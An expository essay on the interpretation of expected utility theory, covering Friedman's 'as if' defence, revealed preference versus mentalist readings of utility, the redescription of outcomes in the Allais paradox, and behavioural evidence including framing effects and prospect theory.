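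Hausman grants that some faults are harmless. A broken air conditioner hardly matters in Alaska, and the better a car's record over many years, the less we need a mechanic to inspect it. In a footnote, Friedman accepted that questionnaires about people's motives can help economists revise a theory that has failed, though he thought them nearly useless for testing one. If so, it is hard to see why the same information would be worthless to someone deciding how far to trust a theory that has not yet failed.

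### Whether the curves predict

The "as if" defence depends on a record of successful prediction, and in 1948 there was hardly any. Friedman and Savage offered what they called a crude test, but they chose the shape of the curve to fit the five facts, which were already familiar. That is legitimate as a first step, and Friedman said in 1953 that one economist may build a hypothesis from the same facts that another uses to test it. But he also required economists to derive new facts from a hypothesis and check those.

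A curve does have consequences for other choices. If the example's curve still steepens at an income of $50,000, a woman with that income and the same risk of fire will refuse even a fair policy, because her expected utility is 9,900 without insurance and about 9,742 if she pays $200 to be covered. If people on $50,000 insure their houses anyway, the economist must move the bend in the curve or give them a different curve.

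The first attempts to measure utility curves grew out of conversations with Friedman and Savage. At Harvard in 1948 and 1949, the statistician Frederick Mosteller and a psychology student, Philip Nogee, offered people gambles for small amounts of real money and used their choices to measure their utility for money. Economists have been fitting utility functions to choices ever since. Some now think the effort has failed, because a curve that fits a person's past choices has seldom helped much in predicting her choices in a new setting.

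Moscati (2024), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, reviews evidence that makes this plausible. Preferences between lotteries are fairly stable over time, but they vary with the kind of decision. People seem more averse to risk when they insure their homes than when they insure their cars, so a curve fitted to one set of policies will wrongly predict choices about the other. People also sometimes prefer lottery A to lottery B when their preferences are measured by one method, and B to A when they are measured by another that should, in theory, give the same answer.

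Friedman's standard is comparative, so a defender of expected utility can ask for a theory that does better. She can also narrow the domain, using one utility curve for house insurance and another for car insurance. Each narrowing protects the theory but reduces what it predicts, until the curve for each kind of policy is little more than a record of who bought it. Friedman saw this danger in other people's theories. When a critic of profit maximisation claimed an "irresistible tendency" for firms to price at average cost, but allowed that they charge less when competition is stiff and more when demand is strong, Friedman asked what kind of evidence could contradict the claim. An economist who fits a new utility curve to every kind of purchase should be able to answer the same question.

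### Behavioural models as "as if" models

Behavioural economists, who revise the theory to fit the choices people make in experiments, have often rejected Friedman's method. Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein wrote in 2004 that the final test of a theory is how accurately it identifies the real causes of behaviour. Nathan Berg and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer replied in 2010 that behavioural economists' own models fail this test. Most of these models, including prospect theory, still have people weight the value of every outcome, add up the results and pick the option with the highest total, using more parameters than expected utility theory does. If ordinary people do not calculate expected utilities, they can hardly be calculating something more complicated.

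Gigerenzer suggests instead that people follow simple rules. In 2006 he and two colleagues proposed one, the priority heuristic. A person choosing between two gambles first compares their worst outcomes. If these differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, she takes the gamble with the better worst outcome. If not, she compares the chances of the worst outcomes and takes the gamble with the smaller chance if they differ by at least 10 percentage points. Otherwise, she takes the gamble with the larger top prize. She does not use the rule when the choice is easy, for instance when one gamble pays at least twice as much on average as the other.

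The rule yields the Allais choices. The worst outcome of Gamble 1 is $500,000 and that of Gamble 2 is nothing. The difference is well over a tenth of $2,500,000, so she takes Gamble 1. In the second situation, Gamble 4 pays $250,000 on average and Gamble 3 pays $55,000, so she takes Gamble 4 without needing the rule. (The rule would lead her to the same choice, because both gambles can pay nothing, with chances of 90 and 89 per cent, and Gamble 4 has the larger prize.)

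Moscati argues that this is also an "as if" model. To apply the rule, the person has to work out both average payoffs, see whether one is twice the other, and then find a tenth of the largest prize. These sums are easier than those in expected utility theory, but most of us do not notice ourselves doing them. The rule also leaves out every outcome between the best and the worst, including the 89 per cent chance of $500,000 in Gamble 2. Experiments suggest that people pay attention to such outcomes.

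One reply is that the calculations go on unconsciously. Moscati thinks this is a less candid form of the "as if" reading, since the only evidence for the hidden calculations is that they would produce the choices we observe. His argument is too quick, because psychologists have other evidence about processes that people cannot report, such as how long a decision takes and what a person looks at before making it. But his criticism does apply to a theorist who has no such evidence.

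It is no more realistic to say that people just rank the available lotteries and choose the top one, without any arithmetic. That would require complete, transitive and stable preferences, which people often don't have.

Moscati does not think any of this discredits the models. Psychologists explain risky choices by intelligence, personality and emotion, and economists by preferences or rules of thumb. Nobody yet knows which of these, if any, correspond to what happens in the mind, so he recommends suspending judgement about the mechanisms while expecting the models to get observable choices right. He compares the situation to quantum physics, where several respectable theories posit different unobservable entities. He allows that advances in neuroscience may change the situation.

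Unlike Friedman, he thinks economists want explanations as well as predictions. In his view, a mechanism that may be fictional can still serve as an explanation. It helps economists organise their thinking, repair a model that has failed, and ask how choices would change if part of the mechanism changed.

The "as if" reading is hardest to defend when the model is used to predict the effect of a new policy. Suppose a government is considering making lotteries print the odds on every ticket. In Friedman and Savage's model, people already buy as if they knew the odds, so printing them should make no difference. If buyers have been overestimating their chances, sales may fall, and the model's prediction will be wrong however well it fitted earlier sales. Asking a few hundred buyers what they thought their chances were would have given some warning.

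## Revealed preference and the meaning of utility

Friedman's "as if" reading of expected utility theory leaves open whether people have utilities at all, but two other readings answer that question. On the revealed-preference reading, a preference is just a pattern of actual or possible choices, and a utility function is a compact description of that pattern. On the mentalist reading, preferences, beliefs and utilities are real mental states that cause people to choose as they do.

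*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) traces the first reading to a 1938 paper in which Samuelson tried to remove utility from economics, because most economists thought that nobody could measure it. He replaced it with a condition on purchases. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded a second, she must not buy the second on a day when she could afford the first. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the condition and showed that it then has the same implications for demand as the older theory of preferences. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now fit such functions to observed choices and use them to predict choices among new options.

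An economist can do all this without any view about the mind, so Beck separates the technique from two claims often attached to it: that choices are the only evidence economists should use, and that preferences are nothing but patterns of choice. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended both in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). According to *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012), Gul and Pesendorfer hold that economists should test theories only against evidence about choices, that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory, and that economists should represent choices as the maximisation of some function. On this view, a recording of what people looked at before they chose would not count for or against expected utility theory.

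Dietrich and List reply that a theory can be about something other than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Physicists see trails in a cloud chamber and conclude that there are electrons, and Dietrich and List think that preferences and beliefs are real in the same way. They add that the evidence available to any science changes, since better instruments let scientists observe what they could once only speculate about. In Hausman's view, a person prefers A to B when she judges A to be better, taking into account everything she considers relevant.

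### "Because it had higher expected utility"

The woman with the square-root utility function took a sure 50 over an even chance of 120. An economist might say that she chose the 50 because it had higher expected utility, 7.07 against 5.48.

For a mentalist, this is a claim about causes. The numbers measure how much she wanted each option, given what she believed about the odds, and the stronger desire produced the choice. The claim could be false even though she took the 50, because she might have taken it to please the experimenter. The claim also implies that her choice depended on her beliefs. If she had thought the chance of the 120 was two in three, the gamble would have had an expected utility of 7.30 and she would have taken it.

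On the revealed-preference reading, the numbers summarise the woman's choices, so the economist seems to be saying that she took the 50 because she is someone who takes the 50. Critics object that a choice can't explain or cause itself. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that these objections assume the wrong account of explanation, and that revealed-preference theorists should think of explanation as unification, bringing many facts under one pattern. The square-root curve would then explain this choice by fitting it into the same pattern as her insurance policies and the bets she has refused. That gives "because" some meaning, though a rather thin one, as when we explain a late train by pointing out that trains on that line are usually late in winter.

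Other defenders say that one choice can cause another. Suppose a man chooses coffee over tea. He is then offered two tickets, one that gives him coffee if a coin lands heads and one that gives him tea if it does, and he chooses the coffee ticket. The independence axiom connects the two choices, and perhaps the second would have been different if the first had been. Beck asks us to imagine changing the first choice and nothing else. If somebody jogs the man's arm so that he picks up the tea, he will still want the coffee ticket. To change both choices we would have to change whatever produces them, which is what mentalists call a preference.

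### What is left of the norm

The same ambiguity affects the sentence "she should choose A because it has higher expected utility". If utility only summarises choices, higher expected utility cannot be a reason for choosing anything. If the woman had preferred the gamble, the economist would have fitted a different curve that gave the gamble the higher expected utility. When Savage changed his mind about Allais's gambles, he applied the sure-thing principle to his tastes, and a utility function could be fitted only to the resulting preferences. On this reading, any normative force the theory has comes from its axioms, and the theory can show only that someone's preferences are inconsistent.

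Some philosophers think the revealed preference interpretation makes the theory too weak. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* reports the argument that a theory that infers preferences from choices cannot restrict choice in new situations. For example, someone choosing for the first time between a job abroad and a job near her parents reveals a preference whichever she takes. The completeness axiom also becomes trivial for any choice she actually faces because, in Gilboa's words (quoted by Stefánsson), "the choice that we observe is defined to be the preferred one."

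Surprisingly, Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, recommends the mentalist reading for description but argues that normative uses require the behavioural one, on which probabilities and utilities merely represent an agent's preferences. The mentalist reading suits description because a psychologist who wants to explain choices needs something that could cause them. The normative half of his view makes sense given what a representation theorem proves.

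Suppose the strength of a man's desire for money really does grow with the square root of the amount, but he always chooses the option with the higher average payoff. He takes an even chance of 120 over a sure 50, although the 50 is worth more on his own scale. His preferences satisfy every axiom, since choosing by average payoff is the same as maximising expected utility with u(x) = x. The theorem shows only that some function fits his preferences, so it gives no support to a mentalist who may feel that he ought to maximise the expectation of what he really wants. On the behavioural reading, the function that fits his preferences is his utility function, so any argument for the axioms is also an argument for maximising expected utility.

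A mentalist could deny that the example is possible, because nothing could make it true that the man's desires follow the square root if he never acts on them. But that amounts to saying that preferences among gambles fix utilities, which is Okasha's behavioural reading. She could instead look for an argument that does not rely on the axioms, such as the claim that maximisers do better in the long run. Marschak tried that argument and could not make it work without an implausible assumption.

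Dietrich and List do not contest this half of Okasha's view, since they set normative questions aside and defend mentalism only for economics as a science of behaviour. Hausman's account suggests a position between the two readings. If preferences are judgements about which option is better, and utility is a numerical summary of those judgements, then the axioms govern something a person can reflect on and defend. This account makes sense of Savage's revision, since he still felt drawn to Gamble 4 but no longer judged it better. If preferences were only choices, we would know that he chose Gamble 4 and later Gamble 3, but not whether he had corrected a mistake or his tastes had changed. So normative uses seem to need a behavioural reading of utility together with a mentalist reading of preference.

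Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* makes clear a drawback of that combination. If having a utility function just means having preferences that satisfy the axioms, then a rational agent has to satisfy all of them, including completeness, and Aumann could not see why rationality should require completeness. If utilities are psychologically real, someone with gaps in her preferences might still be maximising expected utility, but the theorem could not show that she was.

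### Coffee, tea and wasabi

In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Johanna Thoma (2021) disputes the descriptive half of Okasha's view. Thoma imagines someone who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants steady nerves. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, a theorist must rank outcomes such as "coffee on a quiet day" and "tea before a meeting". But the ordinary explanation mentions only two simple desires, and the woman may never have formed preferences about such detailed outcomes. Thoma concludes that the theory's preferences are best treated as summaries of choices, and that these summaries can help us find the simpler desires behind the choices. On this interpretation, the theory also covers habits, impulses and the behaviour of the rats and pigeons to which researchers have applied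 it.

Beck replies that people can have mental states they are not aware of. The woman's preference can be whatever mechanism makes her choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings. He adds that calling a utility function a description of that mechanism is a stronger claim than calling it a summary of her choices. If we had watched her only on quiet days, a function that always ranks coffee above tea would perfectly summarise the choices we saw but misdescribe the mechanism.

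This argument works against someone who counts only the choices that people have already made. A revealed-preference theorist who includes possible choices can say that the function is wrong because it misdescribes what the woman would do before a meeting. The two sides then agree about every choice she would make, but disagree about whether anything besides choices can help us discover what she would choose. Dietrich and List seem to be right that it can. If the woman tells us that coffee makes her jumpy, we learn something about what she would choose on meeting days before we have observed one.

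Beliefs cause revealed-preference theorists more trouble. In another of Thoma's examples, a diner called Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. If we infer that she likes eating wasabi by the spoonful, we will predict her later choices badly. Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) accepts that economists must therefore describe options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs, which she calls a limited mentalism. She says the descriptions must also include any feature the agent perceives that affects the choice. Preferences can still be patterns of choice, but between options as the agent sees them.

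Beck objects that a feature affects someone's choices only because she cares about it, so Thoma is still relying on motives under another name. But an experimenter can often find out which features affect choices by adding and removing them and observing what people choose, without any theory of why. The more serious problem is that Thoma's condition is too permissive.

### Nothing, when I could have had $500,000

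Someone who turns down a guaranteed $500,000 and wins nothing may feel much worse than someone who loses an ordinary gamble. If so, winning nothing after giving up the $500,000 is a different outcome for her from winning nothing in an ordinary gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Allais choices conflict with independence only if changes in wealth adequately describe the outcomes.

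As before, let a be the utility of nothing, b that of $500,000 and c that of $2,500,000. Let d be the utility of the new outcome, which only Gamble 2 can produce. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 now means that

b > 0.10c + 0.89b + 0.01d, or 0.11b > 0.10c + 0.01d.

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 still means that

0.10c + 0.01a > 0.11b.

These no longer contradict each other. They require only that

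0.10c + 0.01d < 0.11b < 0.10c + 0.01a,

which is possible whenever d is less than a. With a = 0, b = 100, c = 111 and d = −20, for example, the four gambles have expected utilities of 100, 99.9, 11 and 11.1, so the agent takes Gambles 1 and 4. Savage's ticket table does not move her either. Ticket 1 now gives her one outcome under Gamble 2 and a different one under Gamble 4, so the two situations are no longer the same for the first eleven tickets.

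This does not depend on feelings. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of an Allais choice made near the end of one's life, with a draw that takes place after one's death and a prize that goes to one's children, who never learn of it. Nobody will be disappointed, yet a person who likes predictable results might still make the Allais choices. The book proposes describing the outcome as "nothing, and I took a risk I could have avoided". It treats an example of Mark Machina's in the same way. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben, and would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", no utilities fit her preference, because the average of two numbers cannot be greater than both. Utilities do fit once "Abbie gets it by a fair toss" is a separate outcome.

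It is hard to see where redescribing outcomes to fit the theory should stop. For any record of choices, we can assign a utility of 1 to "doing what the agent did on that occasion" and 0 to everything else. Any behaviour, whether of a person, a pigeon or an AI system, then maximises expected utility, so the theory no longer excludes anything.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies that few scientific theories have testable consequences by themselves, and that expected utility theory has them once we add assumptions about what an agent wants and believes. For example, we can safely assume that players in the world chess championship want to win, so we would notice if their moves did not serve that end.

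The Allais choices show how such a test might go. Suppose an economist has found that a woman's other choices fit the square-root curve, so that $500,000 is worth 707 to her and nothing is worth 0. For her to choose Gambles 1 and 4, d would have to be below −8,033, which means that losing after turning down the $500,000 would be more than eleven times as bad for her as winning $500,000 is good. The economist can reasonably doubt that and ask her about it. But this defence is more useful to mentalists than to Gul and Pesendorfer, who could not count her answer as evidence.

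### Which differences count

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains because climbing frightens him, staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, and climbing to staying at home because he thinks it cowardly to stay behind. These preferences are circular unless staying at home after refusing to climb is a separate outcome from simply staying at home. Under Broome's rule, it is separate only if Maurice could rationally prefer one to the other.

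The rule prevents the theory from becoming empty, but it requires someone to decide which preferences are rational before the axioms can apply to anyone. The axioms had looked attractive partly because they did not require anyone to judge a person's tastes. The rule also does not settle the dispute between Allais and Savage, who disagreed about something very close to whether a prudent man may reasonably care that he gave up a guarantee.

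Others let the agent decide which differences between outcomes count. James Dreier made a proposal of this kind in 1996, and Roberto Fumagalli argued in 2020 that a theorist may add a feature to an outcome only after showing that the agent's preferences track it. Because this requires evidence, a theorist cannot invent a new outcome each time a choice fails to fit the theory. As a norm, it is very lenient. A woman who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to an orange and an orange to an apple escapes criticism if she really cares which alternative each fruit was offered with. The norm then applies only to people who, on reflection, do not care about the difference. Savage was such a person, since he considered ticket 1 and did not find losing under Gamble 2 any worse than losing under Gamble 4.

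Both proposals share a cost that no choice of limit removes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that any outcome can be a prize in any lottery, and their way of measuring utility depends on this. But nobody can win "nothing, when I could have had $500,000 for certain" in a choice that did not offer $500,000 for certain. Machina's mother has the same problem. A lottery between "Abbie gets it, and not by chance" and "Ben gets it, and not by chance" is impossible, so she can hardly be irrational for having no preference about it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* admits that this loses a popular definition of utility and a popular argument for maximising its expectation. If Okasha is right that normative uses depend on utilities being representations of preferences, the redescriptions that best protect the theory from counterexamples also weaken the argument that people ought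 to follow it. (Another approach, which Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s, replaces lotteries with preferences among propositions and avoids the impossible lotteries, but it is even further from anything a person could choose.)

### What a record of choices can establish

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave two examples that look alike in a list of choices, because in both an added option reverses the choice between the original two. A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing, but she would have taken one if there had been two. In the other example, a woman accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but she would have gone home if he had offered her a choice of tea or cocaine.

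In both examples an extra option that the person does not take reverses her choice between the other two. No fixed ranking of "apple", "nothing", "tea" and "going home" can fit these choices, so both people violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects were willing to obey when someone pointed out a violation. Yet neither person is confused, because the guest cares about not taking the last apple and the visitor has learned something about her host. A third person might make the same reversal because she was tired and chose at random.

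A revealed-preference theorist can try to separate these cases by observing more choices. He can have the host press the guest to take the apple, or let the visitor hear about the cocaine from somebody else before she is invited to tea. If the guest now takes the apple, manners probably explain her first refusal. This is a good method, but the idea of varying the host's behaviour came from knowing about manners, not from the list of choices.

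Sometimes a record of choices also lacks the variation needed to tell preferences apart. Beck borrows an example from Guala in which two neighbours, Tony and Vince, both give nothing towards a Christmas fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony would like the fair to happen but thinks nobody else will pay, which he regrets. As long as nobody else pays, their choices are identical. Tony's regret is a reason to expect, even before anyone else pays, that he will contribute if his neighbours start to and that Vince won't. Someone who accepts only choices as evidence can't learn of this difference until others contribute.

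A person's choices can show whether any utility function fits her behaviour under a particular description of her options. A function that fits may predict well as long as the features left out of the description stay the same. But choices alone cannot show that she sees her options that way. An experimenter who records a subject choosing Gambles 1 and 4 has shown that she does not maximise the expected utility of money. To say that she violates the independence axiom, he also has to know whether getting nothing from Gamble 2 would be the same to her as getting nothing from Gamble 4, and it would be sensible to ask her.

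## The evidence from behavioural economics

Most experimenters who test expected utility theory describe the outcomes as sums of money and count the people whose choices do not fit any utility function for money. Economists were slow to take these results seriously. Mongin dates the change to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the Allais choices went from being little more than an ingenious curiosity to being the standard evidence that the theory is false as a description of behaviour. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory probably contributed most to this change.

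### Shared outcomes and divided chances

Kahneman and Tversky posed a version of Allais's problem with smaller prizes. They asked people to imagine choosing between A and B, and then between C and D. The prizes were in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical Israeli family had an income of about 3,000 pounds a month.

| | Chance of 2,500 | Chance of 2,400 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 66% | 1% |
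| B | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| C | 33% | 0 | 67% |
| D | 0 | 34% | 66% |

Lotteries A and B share a 66 per cent chance of 2,400. Replacing that with a 66 per cent chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D, so by the independence axiom anyone who prefers B to A should prefer D to C. But 82 per cent chose B over A, and 83 per cent chose C over D. Psychologists call this the common-consequence effect, in which people's ranking of two lotteries changes when their shared outcome changes.

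The paper reports that 61 per cent made both choices. But if the same 72 people answered both questions, at least 65 per cent must have chosen both B and C, given the separate figures for each, so there is probably an error or a few people answered only one question. Either way, the rate is high compared with earlier studies of such problems, which had mostly found between 27 and 42 per cent, though Slovic and Tversky's 17 out of 29 was close. The prizes may have raised the rate, because giving up a certain 2,400 for a chance of another 100 looks foolish.

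The common-ratio effect, which Allais also described, involves dividing both chances of winning by the same number. Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), tested it with three groups of students, one in ten of whom played for real money.

| | Safer option | Riskier option | Chose the safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (77 people) | $30 for certain | 80% chance of $45 | 78% |
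| Group 2 (85 people) | $30 for certain, if the game reaches its second stage | 80% chance of $45, if the game reaches its second stage | 74% |
| Group 3 (81 people) | 25% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $45 | 42% |

If getting nothing has a utility of 0, then u(30) > 0.8u(45) for a person who prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25u(30) > 0.2u(45), so she should also prefer the 25% chance of $30 to the 20% chance of $45 in the third group.

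The second group had to choose before the game began, knowing that there was a 75 per cent chance that it would end at the first stage with no prize. Their overall chances were therefore 25 per cent of $30 and 20 per cent of $45, exactly as in the third group, but they chose as the first group did. This casts doubt on the usual explanation of the Allais choices, which is that people violate independence. The first two groups chose alike, as independence requires. The second and third groups chose differently, which violates the reduction of compound lotteries, the principle that people care only about final probabilities.

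Tversky and Kahneman think that people in the second group ignored the first stage, because their choice could not affect it, and then treated the $30 as guaranteed. Samuelson recommended the same reasoning with his coin, and Savage with his tickets. People seem to reason this way naturally only when the experimenter has already divided the gamble into stages. Sellers can use this by describing a policy that covers fire but not flood as full protection against fire, which sounds better than a partial reduction in the risk of losing the house. In an unpublished study that Tversky and Kahneman cite, people found a vaccine that halved their risk of a disease more attractive if it gave complete protection against one of two equally likely strains than if it worked in half of all cases.

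### Six hundred lives

Experimenters can also change people's choices by changing only how the options are described. Tversky and Kahneman told students that an unusual disease was expected to kill 600 people and asked them to choose between two programmes. One version described the programmes by the number of people saved. The first would save 200, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72 per cent chose the first. The other version described the same programmes by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of 155 students chose the first.

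The instructions said that the estimates were exact, so "200 people will be saved" means that the other 400 of the 600 die, and the two versions present the same pair of lotteries. Tversky and Kahneman call the effect of such wording framing. University teachers and physicians showed it too. In the lung cancer study, describing the results as deaths also changed people's choices, but it drew more of them to radiation, the treatment with no immediate risk of death, whereas in the disease problem it made people more willing to take risks.

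A theorist can fit the Allais choices by giving up the independence axiom and ranking lotteries with some other formula. But no formula that takes only outcomes and probabilities can account for framing effects, because it ranks the same lotteries the same way however they are described.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's own theory divides a choice into two phases. In the first, a person forms a picture of the problem, leaving out what the options obviously share and rejecting any option that is plainly worse than another. In the second, she values the options as she has pictured them, using two functions that replace the utilities and probabilities of expected utility theory.

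The value function v measures gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, instead of final wealth. It flattens as gains or losses grow, so the difference between gaining $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and $120. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is called loss aversion. If a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size, a person will refuse to bet $100 on a coin toss unless she can win more than about $200.

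The weighting function π converts each probability into a decision weight. Impossible outcomes get a weight of 0 and certain ones 1. The function overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones. A gamble that pays x with probability p, and nothing otherwise, has the value π(p)v(x).

The value function alone can explain the choices in the disease problem. Suppose that v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and v(−x) = −x^0.88 for losses. In the first version the reference point is that everybody dies, so saving 200 people has a value of 105.9, while a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of 278.5/3, or 92.8. In the second version the reference point is that everybody lives, so the certain death of 400 people has a value of −194.9, while a two-thirds chance of losing 600 has a value of −185.6. Loss aversion multiplies both losses by the same number, so it does not change their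 ranking. The same person therefore chooses the safe programme in the first version and the gamble in the second.

Explaining the common-ratio effect requires the probability weights. An illustration could use the same curve, with weights of 0.61, 0.29 and 0.26 for chances of 80, 25 and 20 per cent.

| Option | Value of the prize | Decision weight | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 for certain | 19.9 | 1 | 19.9 |
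| 80% chance of $45 | 28.5 | 0.61 | 17.4 |
| 25% chance of $30 | 19.9 | 0.29 | 5.8 |
| 20% chance of $45 | 28.5 | 0.26 | 7.4 |

She takes the sure $30 over an 80 per cent chance of $45, and then a 20 per cent chance of $45 over a 25 per cent chance of $30, as most of the students did. Reducing a certainty to 80 per cent lowers its weight by 39 per cent, whereas reducing a 25 per cent chance to 20 per cent lowers its weight by only about 10 per cent. If she had used the probabilities themselves as weights, with the same value curve, she would have preferred the chance of $45 both times. Anyone for whom v(30)/v(45) lies between π(0.80) and π(0.20)/π(0.25), here 0.61 and 0.90, will make the same reversal.

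The weights also explain why some people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, without the bends that Friedman and Savage put in the utility curve. People give too much weight to small chances, so they insure against a fire and bet on a jackpot. When the chances are large, they prefer a sure gain to a likely larger one but gamble to avoid a sure loss. Together, these four attitudes are known as the fourfold pattern of risk.

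Tversky and Kahneman called prospect theory an approximate and incomplete description, and accepted that it does not fit some people's preferences. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) noted that it also covered only gambles with few outcomes, and presented a revised version, cumulative prospect theory. This version transforms the chance of getting at least a given amount, as the woman in the example of rank-dependent utility did when she cubed her chances.

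### A norm and a description

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expected utility theory still has wide support as a norm, but theorists no longer generally think it describes people's choices adequately. Since the 1980s, researchers have usually treated expected utility theory as the standard of choice and used prospect theory, or a relative of it, to describe behaviour. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, argued that some separation of this kind is unavoidable.

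Tversky and Kahneman (1986) considered three reasons to expect a normative theory of choice to describe actual behaviour: people pursue their goals fairly effectively and learn from experience, competition rewards those who choose well, and the axioms are so appealing that people presumably follow them. They concluded that these reasons are not enough, because people depart from the theory too often and too systematically.

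In "Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions" (1986), Tversky and Kahneman rank four rules behind expected utility theory by how hard they are to reject. Cancellation, their name for the idea common to independence and the sure-thing principle, ranks lowest, since many theorists had rejected it. Transitivity is next, followed by dominance, the rule that a person should choose an option that is better in one state and at least as good in all the others. Invariance, which ranks highest, requires a person to make the same choice under two descriptions that she would recognise on reflection as describing the same problem.

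Theorists who wanted one theory for both purposes had been removing the lower rules from the norm whenever experiments showed that people broke them. Tversky and Kahneman argued that this could not continue, because people also break the two highest. They asked 150 students to make two choices, knowing that both would count:

| | Options | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A: gain $240 for certain | 84% |
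| | B: 25% chance of gaining $1,000 | 16% |
| Second choice | C: lose $750 for certain | 13% |
| | D: 75% chance of losing $1,000 | 87% |

Together, A and D give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. B and C give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether one wins or loses. Yet 73 per cent of the students chose A and D, and 3 per cent chose B and C. When the experimenters added up the options and showed the totals to 86 other people, all 86 chose the better combination. A scaled-down version with real payments gave much the same pattern as the first version.

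No theory can be both an acceptable norm and an accurate description of choice, because the norm must include invariance and dominance and the description must allow people to violate them. This argument is sound, but it does not show that the norm should be expected utility theory. Rank-dependent utility also satisfies invariance and dominance, so it would serve equally well as the standard that people depart from. The case for expected utility still depends on independence, the rule that Tversky and Kahneman ranked lowest in normative appeal.

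The choice of A and D is a very different violation from the Allais choices. The 86 people all chose the better total, and nobody defends A and D once the options have been added up. People who reflected on the Allais choices in experiments did not agree in this way, and many kept those choices after hearing the argument against them. It is therefore misleading to group both together as departures from rationality, because choosing A and D is a mistake by the chooser's own standards and the Allais choices may not be.

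Hands's account of the normative turn helps to explain why economists accepted the arrangement so easily. If they had begun to treat the theory as a standard in the 1950s partly because it was failing as a description, they already had a use for it when psychologists documented the failure in the laboratory. Behavioural economists also needed a standard in order to call a choice a bias or an anomaly. *A history of the Allais paradox* (Heukelom, 2014) adds that there was a disagreement about what axioms are for. Savage and Friedman were looking for general characterisations of choice, while Allais and, at first, Samuelson treated every axiom as an empirical claim that a single observation could refute. Behavioural economists adopted the stricter view and rediscovered Allais as a forerunner. They used his example but kept expected utility theory as a norm, which he had rejected.

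### When the Allais choices disappear

The division of labour assumes a stable pattern for prospect theory to describe. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, collected 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the common-consequence effect is fragile. It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when people see plain lists of outcomes and probabilities instead of gambles in stages. It tends to reverse when the riskier lotteries split probability evenly between the best and worst outcomes.

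Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problem has all three of the favourable features. Humphrey and Kruse paid their subjects and showed them numbered tickets, and found that at the start about as many people violated the sure-thing principle in one direction as in the other.

A general taste for certainty would not depend on how the problem is laid out. But the results are less of a problem for Allais than for theorists who treat his example as a law of behaviour. He was writing about prudent people who are offered a fortune, and they might well stop caring about a guarantee when only a few dollars are at stake. Few experimenters can afford to pay out fortunes, so large payoffs are nearly always hypothetical, and it is hard to tell whether the size of the prize or the lack of payment produces the effect. The reversals are harder to reconcile with his account, because a preference for guarantees gives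 no reason to expect them.

Some apparent violations of expected utility theory may also be due to random error. Suppose that everybody slightly prefers a sure $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $45, but that random errors lead 20 per cent to choose the gamble. Dividing both chances by four gives a choice between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45, and makes the difference in expected utility four times smaller. If the errors stay the same size, they will affect more choices, and on one standard model of such errors (the logit) only 59 per cent of people will choose the 25 per cent chance of $30. If a person's errors in the two problems are independent, 33 per cent of people will choose the safer option first and the riskier one second, and 12 per cent will do the opposite. An experimenter would find a clear common-ratio effect even though everybody's preferences satisfy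 the independence axiom.

Errors of this kind pull choices towards an even split but not beyond it, at least if everyone has the same preferences. In the 1981 experiment, 58 per cent of the 81 people in the third group took the chance of $45, which could easily happen by chance if the true split were even. But in a similar problem in the 1979 paper, 80 per cent of 95 people took the safer option before the chances were divided and 65 per cent took the riskier one afterwards. Explaining that reversal as noise requires a more specific account of the errors.

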